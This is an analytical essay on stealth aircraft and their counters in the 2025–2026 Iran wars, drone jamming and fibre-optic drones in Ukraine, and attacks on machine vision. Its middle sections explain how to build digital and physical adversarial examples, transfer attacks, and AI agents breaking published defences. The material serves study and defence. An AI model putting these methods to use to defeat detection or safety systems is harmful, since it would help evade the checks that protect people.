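Seven B-2s attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) identifies the attack as Operation Midnight Hammer. The bombers dropped fourteen 13,600-kilogram bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz. More than 125 aircraft took part, including fighters that flew ahead of the bombers and other B-2s that flew west over the Pacific as decoys. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that Iran's missile systems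 appeared not to have detected the force.

By then, Israel had been attacking those missile systems for nine days. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* describes how Israeli commandos had hidden drones and missiles inside Iran and used them against air defences at close range. Israel also killed the commanders of the force that ran Iran's strategic air defences. Its air force struck 100 targets in the first 24 hours, and on the fourth day Israel announced that it controlled the air.

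Israel flew F-15s and F-16s as well as F-35s and lost no crewed aircraft. One F-16 navigator claimed that Iran had not fired any surface-to-air missiles. The B-2s therefore crossed a country where conventional fighters were already surviving. Stealth would have protected them against any radar that still worked, but the raid is weak evidence of how much protection they needed. The United States also had a reason unrelated to radar to send B-2s, since no other aircraft in service carried the bomb.

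### The F-35 hit on 19 March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 19 March, a US Air Force F-35A on a combat mission over Iran made an emergency landing at an American base in the region. According to TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* (2026), US Central Command said the pilot was in stable condition and declined to say whether hostile fire was the cause. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "severely damaged" the jet at about 2:50 a.m., according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF F-35 Lands After Taking Fire Over Iran; Pilot Stable* (2026).

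Six months later, the Pentagon's inspector general officially attributed the damage to enemy fire in the September report to Congress on the war, without naming Iran (林, 2026, *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損*). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the aircraft as damaged by Iranian ground fire, based on a news article from the day of the incident.

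These descriptions don't specify what kind of weapon it was. Analysts suggested that an infrared-guided missile hit the F-35, based on a video the Revolutionary Guards released that appears to show the jet through an infrared camera. TWZ could not verify the video but thought that, if genuine, it pointed to a passive sensor like those the Houthis use in Yemen.

Even a genuine video would show only how the Iranians watched the aircraft, because a crew can track a target with an infrared camera and still guide the missile by radio command. 吴 and 张 claim that a portable heat-seeking missile hit an F-35A, which goes further than the official findings. Such missiles rarely reach above about 5,000 metres, so knowing the aircraft's altitude would help test their claim.

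An infrared weapon would still be a plausible explanation, because it would not depend on the radar frequencies at which the F-35 is hardest to detect. Unlike American F-15s and F-16s, the F-35 has sensors that warn of an approaching missile. These could have given the pilot time to react, although no official account describes what the pilot did.

It is also unclear whether the United States lost the aircraft. Cavok Brasil's *Relatório dos EUA revela perda inédita de um F-35A em combate* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office included one F-35A in a table of losses. The pilot landed the aircraft, so Iran did not shoot it down, but the listing may mean that the Air Force will not repair it.

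### The 81 aircraft

By 5 October, the Congressional Research Service had counted 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war, 49 of them drones. The underlying list includes twelve F-15Es. Four were destroyed, three of them by friendly fire over Kuwait, and the other eight had light damage and returned to service. Nieberg (2026) misreads the count in *81 US military fighters, helicopters, and drones have been lost or damaged*, writing that Iranian strikes destroyed a dozen F-15Es.

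Sorting the 32 crewed aircraft by what happened to them gives a very different picture from the total:

| What happened | Number | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian strikes hit them on the ground | 15 | 8 F-15Es, 5 KC-135 tankers, 1 A-10, 1 E-3 radar aircraft |
| Friendly forces destroyed them, by mistake or to prevent capture | 9 | 3 F-15Es, 2 MC-130Js, 4 AH-6 helicopters |
| Combat losses or damage away from base | 5 | 1 F-15E, 1 A-10, 1 F-35A, 1 AH-64 and 1 HH-60W helicopter |
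| Accidents and other incidents | 3 | 2 KC-135s, 1 MH-60 helicopter |

At most five of the 32 cases therefore help show whether a radar or missile crew could deal with an aircraft in flight, and only one of the five aircraft was stealthy. The count is also provisional. Army Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) notes that the researchers work from open sources and cannot see classified damage assessments. Their May total was 42. Nieberg reports that the Pentagon did not answer their questions for the October update.

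The largest group in the table is the 15 aircraft hit on the ground, where an opponent can attack stealth aircraft without having to detect them in flight. None of the 15 was stealthy, but a parked F-35 is as vulnerable to a ballistic missile as a parked F-15, and an attacker can find an air base on a map. The inspector general says that American commanders dispersed their forces, often to new locations, to make them less vulnerable. Dispersal is harder for aircraft that depend on special hangars and repair equipment.

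### Why loss counts do not isolate stealth

Ideally, the contribution of stealth would be measured by comparing stealthy and conventional aircraft that flew the same missions at the same height against the same defences. Such comparisons are almost never possible in war, because commanders choose which aircraft to send based partly on how dangerous the mission is.

The choice of missions for stealth aircraft can make stealth look better or worse than it is. F-35s may meet fewer working missile batteries if they arrive after others have suppressed the defences, but commanders may also save the most dangerous missions for them. TWZ reports that Houthi air defences seem to have led the United States to use stealth aircraft more, which exposed them to more unconventional threats. One F-35 had to manoeuvre to avoid a Houthi missile in 2025. The F-35 was hit over Iran in March 2026 as the Americans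 were moving farther east, into less thoroughly suppressed airspace.

An A-10 also usually attacks from low altitude, within reach of guns and portable missiles, whereas an F-35 can bomb from much higher. The loss of an A-10 and the survival of an F-35 are therefore very weak evidence about the effect of radar cross-section. Drones are an even worse comparison. The United States lost at least 45 MQ-9s, but they are slow, and commanders can accept risks with them that they would avoid with a crewed aircraft.

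Ellis-Jones (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized*, counted 39 aircraft lost and 10 damaged in more than 13,000 American sorties by 10 April. That sortie total includes tankers orbiting over Saudi Arabia as well as fighters bombing eastern Iran, so it cannot provide a useful rate for the F-35. Calculating one would require the number of F-35 sorties within reach of working defences.

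Even that would leave a wide margin of error, because one hit is very little data. Under the usual statistical model for rare events, one observed hit is compatible at the 95 percent level with an expected number of hits anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6. If F-35s had flown 1,000 such sorties, the true rate could be anywhere from one hit in 40,000 sorties to one in 180.

Records of failed engagements would be more informative. If a battery tracked ten conventional aircraft and got a missile lock on eight, but detected ten stealthy ones and got a lock on one, the effect of stealth would be clear even if every missile missed. Both sides have good reasons to keep such records secret.

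### What it cost and how long replies took

Stealth takes a long time to develop, and development has become slower since the F-117. The prices below are in dollars of different years, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Aircraft | First flight of a test aircraft | Entry into service | Price per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | 1977 | 1983 | $111 million, with development |
| B-2 | 1989 | 1997 | $2.1 billion, with development |
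| F-35A | 2000 | 2016 | about $80 million, without development |

Much of this money bought engines, electronics and weapons that a conventional aircraft would also need, so the price of stealth alone is impossible to separate out. The B-2's price is so high partly because the United States spread the development cost over only 21 aircraft.

Stealth also makes aircraft harder to maintain, because a damaged coating or badly fitting panel can strengthen the radar echo. GAO reported in *B-2 Bomber* (1997) that the aircraft needed climate-controlled shelters because moisture and heat could damage its materials. The Air Force flew its B-2 missions over Yugoslavia from Missouri, a round trip of about 30 hours. This kept the bombers based near their hangars but greatly reduced how often each one could attack.

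The F-35's coatings are tougher, but the American fleet was still available to fly only half the time in fiscal year 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Blames Lockheed for Poor F-35 Maintenance* (2025). The Pentagon's inspector general blamed this partly on weak supervision of Lockheed's maintenance. The figure covers every kind of fault, so it can't be attributed to stealth alone. Low availability still raises the price of having stealth aircraft ready when needed, because at 50 percent an air force has to buy two F-35s for each one it can expect to fly.

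F-35s have flown in combat despite their low average availability. They took part in the January 2026 strike on Venezuela (Wolfe, 2026, *Pentagon Inspector General Highlights Continuing F-35 Readiness Concerns*), and senior Air Force officials praised their performance after the fighting with Iran (Ceder, 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). An air force can give deployed squadrons priority for spare parts and technicians, although squadrons at home may then have fewer aircraft to fly.

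Some replies were far cheaper. Serbia already owned the radar and missile it used in 1999, so its main expense was training and moving the battery. Houthi air defences, which TWZ describes as partly improvised, have threatened advanced fighters. Neither example gives the full cost of defending a country against stealth. A defender needs many batteries, because each one covers a smaller area, and also needs sensors and communications that survive an attack.

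The replies to stealth were fairly cheap, but they also took a long time to arrive, and for decades most opponents had no dependable answer. The F-117 was in service for sixteen years before its only combat loss, although the equipment needed to shoot it down existed throughout. The Nebo-M, which combines metre-wave and shorter-wave radars on separate trucks, reached Russian forces only in the 2010s. In the Second World War, by contrast, a new jamming device could lose much of its value within months.

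### Why air forces still buy jammers

The US Air Force retired its last EF-111 jamming aircraft in 1998, less than a year before Serbia shot down the F-117. That left it dependent on EA-6Bs, most of which came from the Navy and Marine Corps. After the loss, NATO sent EA-6Bs to support stealth aircraft as well as conventional ones, and demand for them limited how many strikes NATO could fly. The Navy has since replaced the EA-6B with the EA-18G and is buying new jamming pods for it.

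Most combat aircraft are still not stealthy, which is reason enough to buy jammers, but stealthy aircraft can also need them against long-wavelength radars. German measurements of an F-117 model put its frontal cross-section at 4 square metres or more around 100 megahertz. If its cross-section to a fire-control radar were, for illustration, 0.01 square metres, hiding it from an otherwise identical radar at the longer wavelength would take at least 400 times as much jamming power. A large jamming aircraft can supply that much power, which is usually more than a small fighter can.

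Jammers that can disrupt radio links also become more useful as defenders rely more on networks instead of single powerful radars. But jamming can warn the defender that a stealth attack is coming, so a commander may prefer to keep the jammer silent until a radar becomes dangerous. If infrared-guided missiles are the main threat, a radar jammer does little except disrupt any radar or radio link that helps aim them.

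### How long the advantage lasts

*Airpower, Attrition, and Air Superiority*, a March 2026 commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that stealth remains decisive as part of a larger force. The United States lost 382 of its 833 F-105 fighters in combat in Vietnam. In the first weeks of the 2026 war, by contrast, American and Israeli aircraft struck thousands of targets in Iran without a confirmed crewed loss to Iranian air defences. The commentary treats the damaged F-35 as a sign of resilience because the aircraft returned after being hit.

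The magazine belongs to an association that lobbies for the Air Force, and its claim of no losses was soon out of date, because an F-15E and an A-10 went down in early April. Neither aircraft was stealthy, so these losses do not count against stealth. The comparison with Vietnam is also loose, because it sets one aircraft type's losses over years of war against three weeks of fighting. Much else had changed in between, including precision bombs, satellite intelligence and the means of attacking air defences.

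Those who think stealth's advantage is temporary can point to VHF radars, infrared sensors and receivers placed away from the transmitter, which all work around the measures that protect an aircraft from ordinary fire-control radars. Computing and communications also get cheaper, which makes it easier to combine weak detections, while an aircraft's shape is fixed for its 30 or 40 years of service.

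The disagreement is about whether a defender can make these sensors work together while under attack. A radar that detects an F-35 is of little use if bombs have destroyed its command post or the missile battery never receives the track. The evidence so far favours stealth on this point, but the defenders have been weak. CSIS describes Iran's air defences in 2025 as a poorly integrated mix of systems, some of them obsolete. Serbia's missiles dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

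The war in Ukraine could have provided a better test. Ukraine dispersed and moved its missile batteries, and Russia failed to win control of the air even though it struck more than three-quarters of their sites in the first days. But Russia kept its stealth fighter, the Su-57, out of that air war, according to CSIS. No stealth aircraft has yet had to fight repeatedly through a modern, well-connected air defence that was still intact.

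On the record so far, stealth appears to be a long-lasting advantage against radar-guided defences, but there is little evidence that stealth aircraft can do without the rest of an air force. How much longer the advantage lasts will depend heavily on the opponent. It could last for decades against a country with a few unconnected batteries, but it may already be much smaller against China, which has metre-wave radars, large numbers of missiles and its own stealth aircraft to practise against.

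## Machine vision and its own contest of attack and defence

The contest between small drones and jammers in Ukraine has moved much faster than the radar contest did. A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot steers it into the target over a second radio link. When the drone is near the target, the pilot may be 10 kilometres away and a jammer on the target only 100 metres away. If both transmit the same power in all directions, the jamming reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. A Ukrainian official said in summer 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

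Some drone makers got around the jamming by replacing the radio link with an optical fibre, and others by adding a computer that could finish the attack using a camera.

### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies. The fibre carries video back and commands out, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia and Ukraine had both used such drones occasionally since 2022, but *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their first use at scale to August 2024, when Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region. In January 2025, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukrainian jamming there had brought down every Russian drone except those on fibre, according to *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025).

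Ukraine withdrew from Kursk in March 2025, after losing 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did. Sutea partly credits the fibre drones. Kursk suited them unusually well because the Ukrainian force depended on a single supply road.

Ukraine then copied the design. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that the armed forces received 352,000 fibre drones between July 2025 and January 2026, or nearly 60,000 a month. The maker of one Russian model claims that Russia produces up to 50,000 a month. But fibre drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. The spool weighs over a kilogram, so the drone can carry less weight in explosives and batteries, and one bad kink in the fibre can ruin the spool. Ukrainian companies wind most of their spools on home-made machines, while Russia buys them ready-wound from China.

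Most units fly these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, though RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres. The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russian developers had also built fibre drones that relay radio signals to other drones, for a total range of up to 60 kilometres. The last part of that route depends on radio, so a jammer near the target becomes partly useful again.

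Fibre-optic control avoids the jamming contest more completely than stealth did. Radio jammers have no effect on a drone that uses only fibre, and the countermeasures Sutea lists are instead shotguns, physical barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors. The contest now depends on the cable's range and reliability and on whether defenders can spot the drone in time to shoot it.

### Drones that steer by camera

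A drone with onboard vision still needs a pilot for most of the flight, to fly it to the area and pick a target on the screen. The computer then keeps the target in the middle of the picture and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The computer takes over for the last several hundred metres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*.

Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, and in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target (Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*). According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use began in 2025 for small FPV drones and in 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*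 (2025), a Ukrainian pilot describes attacking what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away and says the drone could not have hit it without machine vision.

Long-range drones also navigate by camera, comparing the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images to find their position without GPS. Ukraine's defence ministry describes this method in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Russia's Geran attack drones do the same with Google map imagery, according to Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026), so jamming satellite navigation is less useful against them.

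These systems vary a lot in how much they do alone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that they typically handle single functions, such as tracking or the last stretch of navigation, and don't find, select and attack targets by themselves. One Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the targeting system their unit had tested was "still raw" and bad at following vehicles over rough ground.

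Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. Some newer Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using a small computer that costs about $100. Kryzhanivska also cites a Ukrainian analyst who argues that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their optical guidance. This is an inference about Russian motives, but the method would make sense because target-recognition models improve with pictures from real attacks.

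### Stripes and decoys

A radio jammer can't stop a drone that steers by camera, but the opponent can change what the camera sees. In June 2026, Russian army trucks began to appear with white paint over their usual dark green. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, both extending over the wheels and tyres.

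Russia paints zebra stripes on military trucks to confuse the recognition models in Ukrainian drones. Developers train these models on thousands of pictures of Russian trucks, nearly all in standard camouflage, so the models rely partly on the camouflage to identify a truck (Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026)). A striped truck looks unlike anything in those pictures, which Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, calls being "out of distribution". He expects any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life" (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026)). Developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the model, however, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

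Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work, but there are good reasons to expect little from them. A Ukrainian commander quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* calls the striped vehicles easy prey. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) says that people still fly the drones remotely and can easily recognise a striped truck. Once the pilot has selected it, software that only follows the selected part of the picture doesn't have to recognise it as a truck, and the sharp contrast may even make it easier to follow. The UNITED24 Media article says that paint does nothing against thermal cameras, although an expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says some paints also reduce a vehicle's heat signature.

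Decoys are a more established method, and they work on people as well as software. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported on 2 December 2026 that Russian troops place dummy rocket launchers in plain view near well-hidden real ones. Unarmed drones with Luneburg lenses look enough like armed ones on radar that defenders have to treat them as threats. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites press reports that these drones make up half of some attacks.

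Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should now aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classifying and deciding. Maurin acknowledges that no one has observed the proposed effect on automated classifiers, and expects it to fade once developers have examples of the fakes to train on.

Decoys have also lost some of their cost advantage. Russian decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. But Ukraine now has an interceptor drone that costs $2,500.

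Machine vision is a way out of the radio contest in the same limited sense that heat-seeking missiles were a way out of the radar contest. Jammers lose most of their effect in the final approach, and defenders respond with paint and dummies instead of transmitters. But the side that adopts machine vision enters a second contest, over what the opponent can make the sensor report. Painting stripes is a crude first move in that contest because it requires no knowledge of the model.

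### Adversarial examples

An attacker who can study the model can do much better by making an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a learned model gets it wrong.

Take a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. To the model it is a list of 3,072 numbers, $x$. During training, developers use a loss function, $L$, to measure how far the model's answer is from the correct label, $y$, and adjust the model to reduce it. The attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. The simplest method calculates how the loss changes with each number and moves every number by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

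$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

No single change is noticeable, but they all shift the model's output in the same direction. If the numbers all matter about equally, the combined effect is about 55 ($\sqrt{3072}$) times that of random noise of the same size, because most of the noise cancels out. Stronger attacks repeat the step hundreds of times and recalculate the directions each time.

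An attacker normally can't edit the pictures inside an enemy drone. A physical attack has to use something the camera will photograph, such as a printed patch, and the patch must work from many distances and angles. The designer therefore simulates many random views, $t$, and looks for the pattern $p$ that gives the largest average loss:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L\big(f(t(x,p)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

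where $f$ is the model. This can work on solid objects. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recall a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern led a vision program to classify it as a rifle.

An attacker doesn't always need the real model. Models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, so an attack designed on a home-made substitute may also work on the original. In war, the enemy can sometimes recover the original from a drone that crashes without exploding.

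### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Frequency hopping performs very well in a test against a spot jammer, but a real opponent would switch to barrage jamming. Tests of defences against adversarial examples have the same problem. A defence that stops earlier attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them. Most of the original papers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the original papers had tried.

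One defence made the model's output change sharply after tiny changes in the input, so the gradient no longer gave attackers a useful direction. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 small random changes to recover the underlying gradient, and accuracy fell from 50 percent to 0.16 percent. Another defence compressed each image to remove the attack. Once the attackers included the compression step in their calculation, they had to change about 15 pixels, the same as for a model with no defence.

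A third defence combined the votes of many models. Its designers had reported nearly 40 percent accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel value by half the full range. Changes that large can turn any picture plain grey, so the designers should have suspected that the test was faulty. The new attack cut accuracy to 5 percent with changes of about 3 percent of the range.

Adversarial training is one defence that keeps some of its value. Developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the correct answers for the altered pictures. By 2025, the best published models correctly classified well over 90 percent of unaltered pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object, and roughly three quarters when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3 percent. On ImageNet, a harder test with a thousand kinds of object, the best result was around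 60 percent against changes half as large.

This is real progress on a narrow problem. An attacker could still fool the model on about one CIFAR-10 picture in four. The scores also cover only changes too small to notice, while a soldier could use paint to make visible ones.

AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks without human help, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote that such attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents broke 87 percent of defences written as exercises, but only 37 percent of those from real research code. On the research code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 percent and its later Opus 4 broke 30 percent, although the two scored almost the same on the exercises. Much stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably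 higher.

Automated attacks that take little effort to run would help both sides, since developers can use them to find weaknesses before the enemy does. They help less with physical camouflage. An attacker can break a defence in software with a copy of the code and some computing time, but a pattern that hides a truck must still work in mud and bad light.

### RAND's case that hiding is hard

RAND's experiments from the early 2020s are the best counterweight to these results. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an enemy could, in practice, use adversarial attacks to hide something valuable from American sensors, and concluded that the danger was smaller than academic research implied.

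Their first experiment measured how much the attacker needs to know. They trained a small network that classified 73 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, then attacked it with the single-step method:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

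Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Secrecy therefore helped, but it saved only ten of the 65 percentage points of accuracy that the attacker could take away. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised accuracy under the worst-informed attack only from 18 to 20 percent. The researchers also tried keeping spare models in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. This meant splitting the data among three models, which made each one weaker, and accuracy under the worst-informed attack fell to between 10 and 12 percent.

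Better networks start with much higher accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary by case. The experiment also let the attacker alter every pixel directly, so it supports the academic worry about models but is weak evidence about battlefields.

The team drove a Jeep around a desert property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches digitally to the models' test pictures, detection fell to nearly zero. The effect was much weaker on the real Jeep. At about 100 feet, the patches led the models to mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

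Whether a patch works at a given distance depends on how many pixels it covers, and a lens with ten times the magnification would show it as clearly from 1,000 feet as the original lens did from 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore go further than their experiment allows when they conclude that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. Any camera sharp enough to show the details of a truck can also show a pattern as large as the truck. Their suggestion of training models to recognise targets from very few pixels is better supported, because a fine pattern blurs away when it covers so few pixels.

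Attack drones also get much closer to their targets than surveillance aircraft do. The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against Russian convoys, can hit a target at 200 km/h, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. At that speed it covers the last 100 feet in about half a second. If its camera were like RAND's, it would make out a small patch too late for the patch to protect the vehicle. It could make out a pattern covering the whole vehicle from several times as far away, which may be enough for the pattern to disturb the final approach.

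The third experiment concerned synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from many echoes collected along an aircraft's path. The researchers simulated corner reflectors, pieces of metal with three faces at right angles that send a strong echo back to the radar. Placing a reflector on each vehicle cut the model's detection score from 57 percent to 32 percent, while scattering reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors brought the score back to 56 percent.

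The recovery is impressive, but the retrained model faced only the attack it had trained on, one reflector at the centre of each vehicle. The standard of Tramèr and colleagues would also require testing it against an attacker who adapts to the retraining, for example by moving the reflectors, adding more or using larger ones. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector could hide a whole scene. They add that bright spots on a radar picture attract attention, so an enemy who relied on reflectors might only invite a closer look.

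They also found that simpler methods can beat sophisticated ones. A program that recognised speakers from their voices was right 82 percent of the time. Adding a calculated, inaudible disturbance cut this to 70 percent, but ordinary static cut it to 56 percent and a slightly lower sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the calculated attack was designed for speech transcription. The result still fits what has happened in Ukraine, where the public examples of deception are house paint and dummies rather than computed patterns.

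### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculate that even if a patch works in 99 percent of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They argue that this is often enough for good software to build a track.

According to an endnote, this assumes uncorrelated errors, as if the patch had a separate 1 percent chance of failing in every frame. But consecutive frames, a thirtieth of a second apart, show the same vehicle from almost the same angle and in the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The Jeep experiment supports this, because its result depended mainly on the drone's height, which changes slowly.

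Suppose a drone watches a vehicle for one minute. If all 1,800 frames were independent, the chance that the patch worked in every one would be

$$0.99^{1800} \approx 0.00000001.$$

If instead the view changes enough to matter only every five seconds, there are just twelve independent chances, and

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89.$$

The same 99 percent patch would then hide the vehicle for the whole minute nearly nine times out of ten. The true figure lies between these extremes and depends on how the drone moves, because a drone that circles its target gets more independent views than one that flies straight at it.

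A single correct frame may not be enough, because trackers usually wait for several detections before reporting a target, to guard against false alarms. If two detections in a row were enough, and errors were fully independent from frame to frame, this would happen about once every five and a half minutes. Correlated errors are better for the defender in this one respect, because when the patch fails, it may fail for several seconds at a time.

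### What "unwinnable" can mean

Defences for machine vision have repeatedly been broken. If winning the contest means building a model that no altered picture can defeat, nobody has come close. Some defences carry a mathematical guarantee, but only against small changes to the picture. Zhang and colleagues are fairly relaxed about the danger, but they accept that "a stubborn adversary will always find a way to break the system".

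But armies rarely need perfection. When a force attacks trucks with cheap drones, the useful measure is how many trucks the deception saves, which depends mostly on timing. Suppose the enemy introduces a new paint scheme every twelve weeks, each scheme halves the detection rate, and the drone makers take three weeks to notice it and retrain their model. The paint then works for a quarter of the time and saves one in eight of the trucks the drones would otherwise have detected. If the drone makers take the full twelve weeks, it saves half.

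Noticing an attack may be the slowest part of responding to it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and that software updates can reach the field in hours, but they give no firm figure for how long discovery takes, which depends partly on luck. A model that misses a hidden truck leaves no record of the mistake. The side painting the trucks has a similar problem, because a driver who survives a trip doesn't know whether the stripes worked or no drone was looking. Both sides therefore learn more slowly than a researcher who can test thousands of pictures in an afternoon.

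The balance changes when a single error can do serious harm. A strike drone that fails to spot a truck can wait for the next one, but a warning system that fails to spot a missile may not get a second chance. False identifications can be worse, since a weapon that selects its own targets might mistake a bus for a troop carrier and attack it. RAND's experiments don't cover that danger, because the team studied only attempts to hide things and left decoys for later work. For these uses, the contest may be unwinnable in practice with a single learned model, even at an error rate that a drone unit would accept.

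Retraining also stays within the countermeasure cycle. A retrained model can recognise a truck despite its painted stripes, but the enemy can then paint a new pattern. A way out of the cycle would have to make paint much less useful. Adding a thermal camera might do this, because the enemy would then have to disguise the truck's heat as well as its appearance.

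## Combining several kinds of sensor

Paint that confuses a camera doesn't change an engine's heat or a radar echo. Sensor fusion takes advantage of this by combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend it as a defence for American surveillance. In their scenario, the United States uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals to search for one valuable enemy vehicle, and a printed patch on the vehicle would fool only the cameras. They also suggest running several models on the same picture at different scales, because a patch that works at one scale probably won't work at all of them.

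The RAND team based this case for fusion on reasoning and did not build a fused system and attack it. Researchers who study self-driving cars have attacked such systems, with less encouraging results. How well fusion protects a system depends largely on the stage at which the system combines its data and on what it does when the sensors disagree.

### Raw data, features and decisions

Most of this research concerns cameras and lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A system can combine the two at three stages.

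The earliest stage at which sensors can be combined is the raw data. A program projects the lidar points onto the camera picture, so that some pixels have a distance as well as a colour, and one model processes the result. This keeps the most information but needs precise calibration. If the two sensors are misaligned by one degree, a point 50 metres away lands almost 90 centimetres from where it should, and the program can assign a pedestrian the distance of the wall behind them. An attacker has to fool only one model, and can do so through whichever sensor is easiest to reach or by disturbing the alignment.

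Alternatively, each sensor has its own network, which turns the data into features. These are lists of numbers that describe edges, surfaces and shapes. Another network merges the lists and finds objects. Many leading models for self-driving cars work this way because it is accurate. An attacker's task is much the same as when a system combines raw data. An altered picture produces altered features, which the merging network mixes with the unaltered features from the lidar. The output doesn't show whether the lidar alone would have found the object.

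The last option is to combine decisions. Each sensor has a complete detector that produces its own list of objects, and a rule or a small model merges the lists. A common rule treats a camera detection and a lidar detection as the same object if their boxes, $A$ and $B$, overlap enough:

$$\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)} > \tau.$$

To hide an object, the attacker has to fool enough detectors to change the merged result. Sometimes moving a box is enough. Two boxes of equal size, offset sideways by a third of their width, have an overlap of exactly 0.5 by this formula, so with $\tau$ at 0.5 any larger shift breaks the match. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, points out that attackers can also target the rule for reconciling sensors.

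### The arithmetic of a vote

Separate detectors are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose that camouflage fools each of three sensors 10 percent of the time, and that the system reports a target when at least two of them detect it. If the failures are independent, the chance that the camouflage defeats the vote is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percent. The chance that it fools all three sensors is only 0.1 percent.

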